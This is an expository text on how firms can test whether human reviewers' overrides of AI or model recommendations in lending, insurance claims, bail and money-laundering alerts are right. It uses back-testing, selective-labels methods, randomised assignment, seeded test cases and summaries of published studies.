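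Few insurers could pay a panel to repeat every review, but they can check a random sample of the accepted recommendations. The northern team accepted 1,960. If the panel re-examined 200 of those, about a tenth, and found 7 errors, the insurer would estimate that the team had missed about 69 errors in total. The 95% interval runs from about 33 to 138, so the team's detection rate could be anywhere from 18% to 47%. That range is wide, but all of it is far below the southern team's 80%.

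Insurance claims suit this method because a panel can often determine the right answer from the policy and the documents. A single loan's outcome can't show whether the decision was right, because borrowers sometimes default on sound loans and sometimes repay reckless ones.

If the lender scored each low-side override by its outcome, the overrides that lost $16,500 would be 92% accurate. In lending, override accuracy is therefore worth reporting only alongside the amounts gained and lost, and it is better to judge whether overrides were right across groups of similar applicants than one by one.

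The lender can look for errors that its reviewers missed among the 6,860 approvals they accepted, because all of those applicants received loans. If self-employed borrowers just above the cut-off defaulted at a rate of 11%, for example, the reviewers were repeatedly accepting unprofitable loans that the model had recommended. The lender has no repayment data for the 2,850 declines that the reviewers accepted.

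### Ranking power before and after overrides

Banks that grade companies can test accepted and changed ratings together by checking whether the final grades separate defaulters from non-defaulters better than the model's own grades did. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter had a riskier grade than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with a tie counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for a model that ranks borrowers at random and 1 for one that ranks them perfectly. The Gini coefficient is 2 × AUC − 1 and equals the accuracy ratio in Tasche's work.

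Suppose a model places companies A, B, C, D and E in grades 1 to 5, where 5 is the riskiest, and that C and E later default. There are six ways to pair a defaulter with a survivor. The model ranks every pair correctly except C and D, so its AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. If an analyst had moved C to grade 5, all six pairs would be in the right order and the AUC would rise to 1. If the analyst had instead moved E to grade 1 because its management was impressive, the AUC would fall to 0.42, which is worse than random.

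A real comparison needs every borrower's grades before and after overrides, over the same period. It also needs an estimate of uncertainty that doesn't treat the two AUCs as independent, because they come from the same companies. One way to get this estimate is to draw thousands of random samples from the bank's borrowers, with replacement, and calculate both AUCs in each. If the AUC after overrides is higher in 97% of the samples, the improvement is probably real.

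Tasche proposes that overrides should not make the ranking worse. If the ranking after overrides is significantly worse at the end of the year, he suggests that the bank may need to revise its override rules. This is a sensible but weak minimum. If analysts change only 3% of ratings, the AUC of the whole portfolio may barely move, however good or bad those overrides are. The AUC also depends only on the order of the grades, so it would stay the same if analysts halved every borrower's probability of default, even though the bank's estimate of its risk would then be badly wrong. The bank therefore also needs to compare predicted and actual default rates.

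The EBA's 2022 consultation paper on model validation included the comparison before and after overrides. The EBA also wanted banks' validation staff, who are independent of the model builders, to measure how much overrides matter by the number of borrowers, the amounts involved and the effect on risk-weighted exposure, which determines a bank's capital requirement. The amounts are relevant because a few overrides on very large loans could matter more than hundreds on small ones.

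One institution told the EBA, in *Response to consultation on supervisory handbook on the validation of rating systems*, that testing overrides would not work for a new model, because nobody has overridden it yet and overrides of the old model respond to that model's weaknesses. It wanted banks to test overrides only in later validations. The EBA (2023) published the final handbook that August. According to Ferrandino's (2024) summary, *EBA Supervisory Handbook on the Validation of Rating Systems*, validators still compare performance before and after overrides, but need not do so when they first validate a materially changed model if past overrides provide little information about it. The handbook is for supervisors and is not binding.

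The ECB's 2019 reporting templates are less demanding on this point. For models that estimate the probability of default, banks report how many customers' ratings were overridden. They also report an AUC, but calculate it from the final grades, including overrides, and compare it with the AUC from when the model was developed. For portfolios with few defaults, the ECB lets banks combine three years of data.

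That comparison can show that the ratings have got worse, but not why. Suppose the AUC has fallen from 0.80 at development to 0.75. If the model's grades before overrides would now score 0.72, the model has deteriorated and the analysts have recovered part of the loss. If those grades would still score 0.80, the analysts have caused the whole decline. The bank would report 0.80 and 0.75 in both cases, though it could explain the difference in the template's comment field. The ECB does not present its templates as a minimum set of tests, and a bank that has kept the model's original grades can calculate their current AUC itself.

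### Breaking results down by reason and reviewer

An average can hide the fact that one kind of override makes money and another loses it. Suppose the 90 low-side overrides that followed the lender's policy on large deposits had three defaults (3.3%), and the 60 based on a reviewer's own judgement had nine (15%). The policy overrides would have made $35,250, while the judgement overrides would have lost $51,750.

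Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time, so the lender should look into it, starting with the scores, since the reviewers may have used their own judgement on riskier applicants. It should also count how many other comparisons it tried. A lender that splits its overrides in 20 unrelated ways should expect about one split to look significant at the 5% level even if none of the differences is real.

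Comparing individual reviewers is harder because they rarely handle the same kinds of case. Suppose Anna and Ben each made 50 low-side overrides. The model predicted eight defaults among Anna's borrowers and four among Ben's, and the actual numbers were five and four. Anna did better relative to the model, with three fewer defaults than predicted, even though Ben had fewer defaults in total.

Even after this adjustment, Anna's result is weak evidence of skill. If she had no skill and the model's predictions were correct, she would still have had five or fewer defaults about one time in six. Both lost money, because default rates of 10% and 8% are above break-even. Anna may be better at judging risky applicants but still approve too many of them.

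The score can't adjust for everything that makes a case difficult. Anna may receive files that other reviewers have found confusing, or applications from long-standing customers whose managers have vouched for them. Random allocation deals with this because, over enough files, each reviewer would receive a similar mix of cases, even in features that nobody recorded. A firm that needs its specialists on particular cases could choose a tenth of the files at random, assign those randomly, and compare reviewers only on them.

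Random allocation also allows a fairer measure of reviewers than the success of their overrides. The lender can add up the profit from every file it gave each reviewer, counting a declined application as zero. This total reflects the loans a reviewer should have stopped and the good applicants they turned away, as well as their overrides, so it also covers reviewers who never override anything. But the total is noisy. If each reviewer gets 1,000 files, approves 700 and sees 3% of those loans default, luck alone would typically move the total by nearly $50,000 in either direction, enough to hide the effect of a few overrides.

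Most firms will have very small samples for each reviewer. If ten reviewers shared the lender's 150 low-side overrides equally and all had the same underlying default rate of 8%, the chance that at least one of them had four or more defaults out of 15 would still be about one in four. That reviewer's default rate would be at least 27%, and a manager looking at a ranking of reviewers would probably want an explanation, even though the high rate was due only to chance.

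In the EU, banks that use their own ratings to calculate capital requirements must analyse the overrides made by each responsible person. The Jeffreys test, which the ECB has banks apply to their rating grades, can help them judge how strong the evidence from a result is. It starts from a very weak assumption about the default rate, updates it with the observed defaults, and gives the probability that the true rate is no higher than the bank's estimate. A low probability suggests that the estimate is too low. For one default among 12 companies in a grade with a 2% estimated probability of default, the test gives about 0.08, which is too high to reject the estimate at the usual 5% level.

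A firm can also temper extreme results by combining each reviewer's record with the team's. For example, it might add 50 imaginary overrides, with the team's 8% default rate, to each reviewer's total. A reviewer with four defaults in 15 overrides would then have a rate of (4 + 4) ÷ (15 + 50), or about 12%, instead of 27%. The number of imaginary overrides should depend on how much reviewers' true default rates differ, which the firm can estimate from several years of results. Until a reviewer has a long record, a high default rate is a better reason to read some of their files than to discipline them.

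### Adjustments to a whole model's output

The same approach works when managers adjust a model's total instead of individual cases, as banks do with overlays on loan-loss forecasts. If a model forecasts losses of $100 million and managers add $10 million, the bank should keep both figures and compare them with its actual losses. If losses turn out to be $106 million, the model's forecast was $6 million too low and the adjusted forecast $4 million too high, so the overlay helped. The overlay would have made the forecast worse if losses had been $104 million.

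The bank also needs to record why it added the overlay and when it expects the risk to pass. Otherwise managers could add a $10 million overlay because they feared falling house prices, and later claim success when an unrelated fraud caused the losses.

Some overlays will look wrong whatever happens. Suppose managers see a 25% chance of a recession that would add $40 million to losses. An overlay of $10 million matches the expected extra loss, but the actual extra loss will be either zero or $40 million. The bank can judge such overlays only over many forecasts, by checking whether recessions were about as frequent and as costly as its managers predicted. It may make only a few such forecasts a year, and overlays on mortgages, credit cards and business loans in the same year aren't three independent tests if one recession would affect them all.

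## Testing overrides when the outcome is never seen

The invented lender will never learn whether the 140 applicants its reviewers declined would have repaid. Without further assumptions, the share of these high-side overrides that were right could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because people's decisions determine which cases get an outcome, or "label". Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives examples from outside lending, including bail, where a court sees how a defendant behaves on release only if a judge grants release, and hiring, where an employer never sees how rejected candidates would have performed.

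Blocked payments leave a similar gap. If an analyst lifts a block, the customer may later report fraud, but if the analyst keeps it, the payment never happens. The bank can recover some of the missing outcomes by phoning customers to ask whether they made the payment, but a customer who was tricked into making a fraudulent payment will say yes.

An analyst who closes a money-laundering alert overrides the software that flagged the transfers as suspicious. Any laundering can continue, but the bank stops looking for it and may never find out that the analyst was wrong. Even if the analyst escalates the alert, the bank may not learn whether the transfers were laundering, because the authorities may not tell it what they found.

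### What the extremes can establish

The lender can at least calculate the possible gain or loss. Suppose, as with the low-side overrides, that each repaid loan earns $750 and each default costs $10,000. Declining the 140 applicants cost the lender $105,000 if all of them would have repaid, and saved it $1.4 million if all would have defaulted. The declines saved money overall if at least 10 of the 140 would have defaulted.

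The low-side overrides lost $16,500, so the two kinds of override together beat the model only if at least 12 of the 140 applicants (8.6%) would have defaulted. This doesn't show how many would have, but it narrows the dispute about the reviewers' judgement to whether a default rate that high is plausible. If nobody at the lender believes such applicants default more than 3% of the time, the overrides are hard to defend.

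Assumptions can narrow the range. For example, if 5% of approved applicants with a given score defaulted, at least about 5% of declined applicants with that score would have defaulted too, provided reviewers chose whom to decline no worse than at random. But that assumption is part of what the lender wants to test. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only bounds for cases where the decision-maker may have seen unrecorded information. Its exact estimates require the recorded data to account for who was selected, and every kind of applicant to have had some chance of approval.

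### Why approved loans are a poor guide

The lender knows what happened to the applicants it approved, but the declined ones might have behaved differently. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusual data that can help test for such a difference. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans it approved in the normal way. A loan counted as bad if the customer fell behind for at least three consecutive months.

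Selection can't explain the whole gap. Monedo normally accepted about 69% of applicants, so even if every rejected applicant had gone bad, the bad rate among all applicants would have been only about 58%. The random sample probably differed in some other way too, perhaps because the applications came from a different period. Still, a lender that judged its model only on accepted loans would probably have been much too optimistic.

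With overrides, the bias can go in either direction. Kozodoi and colleagues mention applicants whom a lender rejects by hand, despite a good score, because of a county court judgment (a British court's record of an unpaid debt). The approved applicants with similar scores would then be safer than the declined ones, and using them to estimate how the declined applicants would have repaid would make the overrides look worse than they were. If reviewers respond to the wrong warning signs, the declined applicants could be the safer group.

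**Reject inference** is the usual name for estimating the missing outcomes statistically. The crudest version treats every rejected applicant as a defaulter, which would make every high-side override right by definition. Another version, parcelling, groups applicants by score and assumes a default rate for the rejected ones in each group, which the lender can set higher than the rate among similar approved applicants. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. Declining the 140 applicants cost the lender $29,750 if they would have defaulted at the 5% rate of similar approved ones, but saved $45,500 if the reviewers had spotted something that doubled the risk.

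Kozodoi and colleagues tested several of these methods, along with one of their own, against Monedo's random sample. They conclude that reject inference has only modest potential to improve a credit model. They found a method for evaluating models more promising. It randomly draws an outcome for each rejected applicant, using a probability from an earlier score, and averages the results over many draws. They estimate that using this method to choose the acceptance rate could raise profits by about 8%.

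Filling in the missing outcomes with the model's own predictions may be a good way to compare two models, but it would be nearly circular as a test of overrides. The lender would be assuming that the model was right about exactly the applicants on whom the reviewers disagreed with it.

### The applicant's record at other lenders

Some of the 140 will have borrowed elsewhere, and a credit bureau may have a record of whether they repaid. This replaces a guess with a real outcome, but only if the other loan was similar. Someone who repaid a $2,000 loan might still have defaulted on $15,000, and a higher interest rate elsewhere could have caused a default that the original loan would not have caused.

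The other lender also chose whom to accept. Suppose 60 of the 140 got a comparable loan within three months and 3 of them defaulted. The 5% default rate applies only to those 60. The other 80 have no outcome, so the number of defaults among all 140 could be anywhere from 3 to 83. The data must also be bought, which *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes can be unrealistic for some institutions.

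### Approving some of the declined applicants at random

A lender can most reliably learn how declined loans would have performed by making some of them. When a reviewer declines an applicant whom the model would approve, the system could pick one such case in ten at random and approve it anyway. The selection has to happen after the reviewer saves the decision, and reviewers should not be able to tell which cases will be picked. Otherwise they might take less care, or find reasons to exempt the cases they feel strongly about.

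At 140 high-side overrides a month, this would produce 168 loans in a year. If 17 of them defaulted (about 10%), the lender would lose $56,750 on the experiment. The 95% interval for the default rate would run from about 6% to 16%, which includes the 7% break-even rate, so a year of data would not quite establish that the reviewers were right to decline these people.

The lender could reduce the cost by approving 20% of the milder disagreements and only 5% of the serious ones. It would then count each loan from the first group five times and each from the second twenty times, so the results still represent all the overrides. This makes the estimate more sensitive to the outcomes of a few heavily weighted loans.

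Borrowers can be harmed too, because a person who gets a loan that a reviewer thought they couldn't afford may end up with debts and a damaged credit record. The lender should exclude cases where the reviewer found fraud or an unaffordable repayment, but its results then won't cover those overrides, which may be the reviewers' best. A bank could similarly release a random share of small blocked payments and cover any losses itself, but it could hardly do this with payments to people under sanctions.

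### How random assignment reveals the quality of overrides

If a firm assigns cases to reviewers at random, it may be able to test overrides without approving anyone against a reviewer's advice. Lenient reviewers will approve applicants whom strict ones would decline, and those applicants' outcomes give some evidence of how the people declined by strict reviewers would have turned out. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such differences between reviewers to train models, and gives lending as one setting where outcomes are missing in this way.

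*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used this idea to test judges' overrides in bail decisions. It covers 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining, overriding 18% of recommendations overall. The outcome was misconduct before the case ended, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, which the researchers could observe only for released defendants.

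Comparing misconduct rates directly would not separate skill from leniency, because a judge might override the algorithm just to release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that group with the 80% the algorithm scored as safest. But the judge had detained some people in the algorithm's group, so their outcomes were missing.

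The researchers filled this gap in several steps:

1. They took all the defendants whose risk score was at or below a given cut-off.
2. For each judge, they calculated the share of this group whom the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released.
3. They drew a line through the 62 judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The point it reached there was their estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had gone free.
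4. They repeated this for a series of cut-offs, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.
5. They estimated what share of judges did worse than the algorithm, after allowing for the noise in each judge's results.

The third step requires random assignment. The judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at a similar time were assigned to judges effectively at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, and a judge who released all of them would have revealed the misconduct rate of the whole group. Many judges released nearly everyone with a lower risk score, so the line often didn't have to extend far.

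Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6 percentage points) and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, though this figure is less certain (standard error 14 points). On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points.

The underlying figures show how this surprising result could happen. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the defendants whom judges released, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. If that estimate is right, the detained defendants were safer, on average, than the released ones. Their misconduct rate would have been about 9%, but an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% estimate would change that figure by about six points.

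The estimates held up fairly well under other methods. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. But when they ignored random assignment and assumed the best or worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, which suggests the differences reflect skill. How often a judge overrode the algorithm didn't predict how well that judge did.

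To copy this method, a bank would need to assign files at random, have enough reviewers with different approval rates, and give them a single goal that it could measure. The judges' legal task was to limit misconduct while releasing most people. A loan reviewer may also weigh profit, affordability and company policy, and could look unskilled if judged only on defaults while doing exactly what the bank asked. If reviewers can also set the interest rate or the size of the loan, their choices could affect whether the applicant defaults.

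The method would also be hard to use at the invented lender, because its reviewers decline only 2% of the applicants whom the model recommends approving. Although the line would need to extend only from 98% to 100%, an error of just 0.1 percentage points in the estimated default rate for all 7,000 applicants amounts to 7 defaults. That would shift the estimated default rate among the 140 declined applicants by 5 percentage points, which could easily reverse the conclusion when the break-even rate is 7%. The method suits firms whose reviewers override often, and would need years of data at a firm like this one.

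### Comparing people, AI and people with AI

A different experiment can test whether the AI improves people's decisions while leaving them the final say. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) propose showing the AI's recommendation to the decision-maker in a random selection of cases and hiding it in the rest.

A lender could do this with 10,000 applications, split into two random groups of 5,000. The figures here are invented.

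| | AI hidden | AI shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 3,290 | 3,410 | +120 |
| Approved and defaulted | 210 | 190 | −20 |
| Declined, outcome missing | 1,500 | 1,400 | −100 |

The lender doesn't know how many of the declined applicants would have repaid. But because it formed the groups at random, about the same number of people in each, N, would repay if they got a loan. Without the AI, reviewers wrongly declined N − 3,290 good applicants. With it, they wrongly declined N − 3,410. Subtracting one from the other removes N, so the AI saved 120 good applicants from refusal, whatever N is. In general:

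Change in wrong decisions = change in approved defaults − change in approved repayments = −20 − 120 = −140

The reviewers therefore made 140 fewer mistakes per 5,000 applications with the AI, although their total number of mistakes is unknown. At the same profit and loss per loan as before, the improvement is worth $290,000, before allowing for chance. An ordinary A/B test would show that approvals rose and defaults fell. In the published version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) point out that such tests don't directly connect the effect on decisions with the effect on outcomes, and that judging the decisions requires this connection.

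The method can't measure exactly how the AI deciding alone would compare with a person deciding. The lender can calculate what the AI would have recommended in every case, but the outcome is missing where the AI would have approved a loan and the person declined it. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds for this comparison, and the bounds are narrower when people and the AI mostly agree.

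The researchers applied the method to 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit, and saw a risk-assessment tool's recommendation in about half the cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when it was hidden and 24% when it was shown. But seeing the recommendation did not significantly reduce mistakes, and there was no clear evidence that the judge overrode the tool correctly. Following the tool alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. The results are interim, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method.

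The Dane County tool did worse than the judge, while the algorithm that Angelova and colleagues studied did better than most judges. The two studies covered different courts and tools, and they also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool at its own cut-off, so the tool was marked down for being harsh overall. A bank would have to choose between these two comparisons. An AI that ranks applicants well but has too strict a cut-off would do well in the first and badly in the second, and the bank could fix the problem by moving the cut-off.

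For the experiment to work in a bank, showing the recommendation must affect repayment only through the reviewer's decision. This condition would fail if the AI also suggested an interest rate, because a cheaper loan is easier to repay. A reviewer's decision on one file also shouldn't depend on whether the recommendation was shown on earlier ones. This is harder to ensure because reviewers who see the recommendation on half their files may learn to imitate it on the rest. The bank could instead show the recommendation to some reviewers and not others, but randomising 20 reviewers would provide far less evidence than randomising 10,000 files.

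### Independent second reviews

A firm that can't run an experiment can ask other experts what they would have done. As with the insurer's panel, the experts shouldn't see the earlier answers, and the files they review should include approvals as well as declines.

Suppose a panel reads the 140 applications that reviewers declined, mixed with 140 they approved that had similar scores, and would decline 84 of the first group and 42 of the second. The panel agrees with 60% of the reviewers' declines, but some of that agreement comes from the panel being strict, because it would also decline 30% of the applications the reviewers approved. The difference between the two rates is better evidence than the 60% alone that the reviewers noticed something in the files that other experts also find worrying.

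Experts may worry about the wrong things. The lender can check for this using the 140 approved loans, whose outcomes it will eventually know. If 5 of the 42 that the panel would have declined default, compared with 4 of the other 98, the panel's opinion seems to predict defaults, though the numbers are small.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using cases where experts consistently agree to help fill in missing outcomes when training a model. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a related approach in simulations, some of which gave the experts a shared bias. The approach performed best in every case except its known failure mode. Agreement is a poor guide when experts make the same mistake. For example, if every underwriter distrusts applicants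 from a certain district, a second underwriter will agree with the first because they share the same prejudice.

A firm should therefore report expert opinions separately from real outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this in medicine, where treatment decisions can prevent doctors from learning whether a patient would have recovered. It uses standard accuracy measures for patients whose outcomes are certain and experts' guesses for the others.

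### Reopening closed alerts

Second review is especially useful for money-laundering alerts, because a bank can reopen a closed alert without exposing a customer to the kind of harm an unaffordable loan can cause. If analysts close 5,000 alerts in a month, the bank could choose 300 at random and have experienced investigators re-examine them. If the investigators would have escalated 6 (2%), the bank would estimate that analysts wrongly closed about 100 of the 5,000 alerts, with a 95% interval of roughly 46 to 215.

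At four hours each, this would take 1,200 hours. The bank could sample more heavily from the alerts with the highest risk scores, as long as it weights the results accordingly, but it should include some with the lowest scores. Otherwise it cannot tell whether analysts are missing a kind of laundering that the software also underrates.

The investigators can tell whether an analyst overlooked suspicious evidence, but usually not whether the money came from crime. They also work from the same records as the analyst, so a well-disguised scheme could pass both reviews. Waiting a few months before reopening the alerts may help, because later transfers or a police enquiry could reveal what the analyst could not have known. The bank should then record separately whether the analyst's decision was reasonable at the time and whether it turned out to be wrong.

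### Appeals and complaints

Appeals provide evidence with little extra work, since firms have to handle them anyway, but they cover only the people who contest a decision. If 14 of the 140 declined applicants appeal and 7 succeed, half of the appeals reveal a mistake. The lender still doesn't know whether the other 126 declines were wrong, so the share of wrong declines among all 140 could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

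People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, but also when they have time, confidence and good paperwork. Few appeals from one group of customers might mean that reviewers treat that group well, or that the letter explaining how to appeal is hard for them to understand. Appeals can also double because the firm adds an appeal button to its app, without any change in the quality of its decisions.

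Firms learn almost nothing from appeals about mistakes that favour the customer, because customers have little reason to contest an overpaid insurance claim or a wrongly closed money-laundering alert. A successful appeal is also only another opinion, unless it leads to an outcome the firm can see. A lender that approves a loan on appeal should track the repayments, because this is one of the few cases where it can learn whether an applicant its reviewers first declined repays.

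### Seeded cases

A firm can test overrides without seeing real outcomes by creating cases whose right answer it already knows. It places these seeded cases in the normal queue, each with a wrong AI recommendation, and counts how many the reviewers correct. If they catch 62 of 100, the estimated detection rate is 62%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 71%.

The right answer to each seeded case must be certain. Suitable cases include an application where the payslip shows half the income that the AI used, or a claim for damage that the policy clearly excludes. An old loan that defaulted is not suitable. The firm should also seed some cases where the AI is right, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score.

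Seeded errors need to resemble the ones the AI makes in practice, including those that are hard to catch. Suppose the 100 cases were half easy and half hard, and reviewers caught 45 of the easy ones and 17 of the hard ones. If four in five of the AI's real errors are hard, the detection rate in everyday work would be about 45% instead of 62%. A firm can build more realistic cases from errors it found in past audits and complaints, with the names and details changed.

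Adding too many seeded errors would change the reviewer behaviour that the test is meant to measure. If the AI is wrong in 4% of the invented lender's 10,000 monthly cases, adding 100 seeded errors raises the share of wrong recommendations to only about 5%. Adding 1,000 would raise it to nearly 13%, and reviewers who find mistakes that often will probably start to look harder for them.

The cases must look real to the reviewer but have no effect outside the test. A seeded loan application must not trigger a payment or a credit check on a real person, and a seeded alert must not end in a report to the authorities. The firm should use fictitious customers, because an error planted in a real customer's file could lead the firm to refuse that customer. Real customers may still wait slightly longer, because the test uses reviewers' time. At ten minutes each, 100 seeded cases take about 17 hours.

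Staff should know that the firm uses seeded cases, but not which cases they are. If reviewers find out about a secret test, they may look for fake customers instead of bad recommendations. They may also override doubtful cases to be safe, particularly if one missed case could affect their pay. With ten seeded cases per reviewer, individual scores would be too noisy to use in pay decisions, so the results are more useful for finding which kinds of error the whole team misses.

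Even a realistic test measures only how well reviewers detect errors, not whether their everyday overrides are right. The invented lender's reviewers may have declined many of the 140 applicants because a business plan seemed weak or an explanation seemed unconvincing. Nobody can write a seeded case with a certain answer for such judgements, so a team could catch 62 of 100 planted errors and still routinely turn away good borrowers.

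## What studies of overrides have found

Human overrides have improved lending decisions in some studies and worsened them in others. They helped most when the reviewer had information about the borrower that the model didn't have. They did worst when the file was complicated or the reviewer had a reason to be lenient. The evidence that reviewers can correct a biased AI is much weaker.

### Giving lenders a slider

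*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 428 suppliers that act as lenders by shipping goods and letting customers pay later. The suppliers had nearly 500,000 customers in total. They all used the Credit2B platform, whose neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 on the likelihood of paying on time and recommended a credit limit.

At the end of November 2018, the platform gave about half of the lenders, chosen at random, a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, and asked them to use it to add their expertise and private information. The other lenders kept the old screen, and neither group knew about the experiment. Lenders without the slider also departed from the model's recommendations. Across the whole sample, the amount lent differed from the recommendation by 62% on average. The experiment compared lenders who had some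 discretion with lenders who had more, so it can't show what would happen if the model decided alone.

Credit2B didn't save the slider settings, so the researchers had to infer overrides from the amounts lent. After the slider appeared, the gap between loan and recommendation grew 18% more among lenders who had it than among those who didn't. Total lending by those with the slider didn't detectably change. They moved credit from some customers to others, mostly through many small cuts and fewer, larger increases.

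Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more among lenders with the slider. Costello and colleagues call this a fall in defaults, but they count a loan as defaulted once it is 1 to 30 days late, which is much milder than the defaults a bank would use to back-test its overrides. These lenders' loans were also less likely to go to a collection agency, and their customers' average Experian credit score rose by 2 to 3 points more, on a scale of 0 to 100.

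The slider made a detectable improvement only for private companies with no social media accounts, and not for listed companies or private companies with accounts. This is probably because the model had little data on the least visible companies, while the supplier might speak to them every week. It fits this explanation that lenders had more often written comments about the customers whose limits they later changed most. Different lenders also adjusted the same customer's limit by very different amounts, so they probably weren't all correcting the same flaw in the model.

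The results were worse for customers who bought from many suppliers. Lenders with the slider gave these customers more credit than the model advised, and the customers' payment record deteriorated compared with the control group's. The lenders may have deliberately accepted worse payment in return for more sales, since orders rose by 68% more among lenders with the slider. That figure is partly based on borrowers' own projections, and it is hard to reconcile with the finding that these lenders' total lending didn't grow. Still, a supplier that back-tested these overrides only on late payment would count them as failures even if they won profitable business.

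The test lasted only two months, and the researchers didn't register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, though they based their choice on earlier research. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Even so, random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most on whether discretion helps. Costello and colleagues describe earlier findings as mixed. Degryse and colleagues found in 2013 that loan officers' discretion helped to predict defaults, but Puri, Rocholl and Steffen found in 2011 that loans approved by discretion performed no differently from others.

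### People against software in car loans

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied 140,000 loan applications that a large US car lender assigned at random to human underwriters or to an automated system. The machine-underwritten loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The default figure is relative, so if 10% of the human-underwritten loans had defaulted, about 9.3% of the automated ones would have. The automated loans also carried higher interest rates.

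In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and software performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. People's performance declined as loans became riskier and more complex, while the software's stayed fairly steady. This casts doubt on lenders' practice of automating the easy cases and sending the hard ones to people.

The car lender's results also seem to contradict the slider experiment, in which people helped with the least transparent borrowers. The explanation may be that the borrowers were hard to assess for different reasons. A new bakery with no published accounts is hard to assess because there is little information, and a flour supplier who visits every week may have some that the model lacks. A car buyer with four existing debts, an unusual loan term and a large trade-in is hard to assess because there are many known facts to combine, which software does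 well. The car lender's results suggest that complexity alone is a poor reason to send a file to a person.

Incentives explain some of the gap too. The underwriters did particularly badly around the thresholds where their interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that the underwriters, unlike the software, had reasons to price loans too low to win customers. The lender might therefore have closed part of the gap by changing how it paid its underwriters, without automating anything.

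The car-loan experiment compared two separate ways of making a decision. It didn't test underwriters who could see the software's recommendation and reject it, so it can't show whether their overrides would have been right.

### Loan officers who could overrule an AI

Chen and colleagues studied loan officers who did have that power, at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, the company let its AI decide every application. Then a regulatory cap on interest rates stopped the company from charging risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, and the AI began rejecting so many applicants that the company struggled to grow. The company hired new loan officers to make the final decision. For each application, the AI recommended approval or refusal, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. An officer then met online for about 30 minutes with the applicant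 and the employee who had handled the application.

The researchers analysed about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them. The sample leaves out applicants whom officers declined, so this figure isn't the low-side override rate, but it shows that officers weren't simply following the AI's recommendations. They also lent more than the AI recommended (CNY 161,846 on average, against CNY 126,947), at a lower interest rate (14.5% against 18.2%) and for longer.

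The officers' loans earned an average profit of CNY 13,153. Chen and colleagues estimate that the AI's terms would have earned CNY 13,377, about 2% more. The officers did slightly better than the AI on 52% of loans but lost heavily on a few.

The larger loans could explain much of this pattern. Suppose the AI recommends lending CNY 100,000 and the officer lends CNY 150,000 at the same rate. If the lender earns 10% on a borrower who repays, the officer's larger loan makes an extra CNY 5,000. If the lender loses 60% on a borrower who defaults, it loses an extra CNY 30,000. An officer who lent everyone 50% more than the AI recommended would therefore produce many small gains and a few big losses without showing any judgement about individual borrowers. Differences in loan size account for 89% of the part of the profit gap that the study's model explains.

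The estimate for the AI is also hypothetical. Where the AI recommended refusal, Chen and colleagues assumed that the company would have made the loan anyway on the AI's terms, and that the borrower would have repaid the same proportion. But following the AI would have meant making no loan. The researchers acknowledge that some borrowers might also have rejected an 18% interest rate. When they replaced the AI's rate for applicants it would have refused with the company's recent average, they got similar results on what helped and hurt the officers. Neither version shows whether approving those applicants was better than refusing them, which a back-test of low-side overrides would need to establish.

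The study is more informative about when officers did better or worse. The researchers took many of their measures from the officers' written comments and the time of each approval. The table gives the main results, converted to percentages of the amount lent.

| Feature of the loan | Officer's contribution to profit, compared with other loans |
|---|---|
| Comments mention family support for the borrower | +0.9% |
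| Comments explain a past or current lawsuit | +0.6% |
| Comments are long | +0.5% |
| An existing client or an acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.2% |
| Officer and borrower come from the same place | −1.1% |
| Officer was behind colleagues in loans approved | −0.7% |
| Officer approved the loan in the last working hour of a Friday | −0.6% |
| Borrower also has loans elsewhere | −1.4% |
| Officer has little experience of the borrower's industry | −0.7% |
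| Officer approved the loan in the half hour before dinner | −0.4% |

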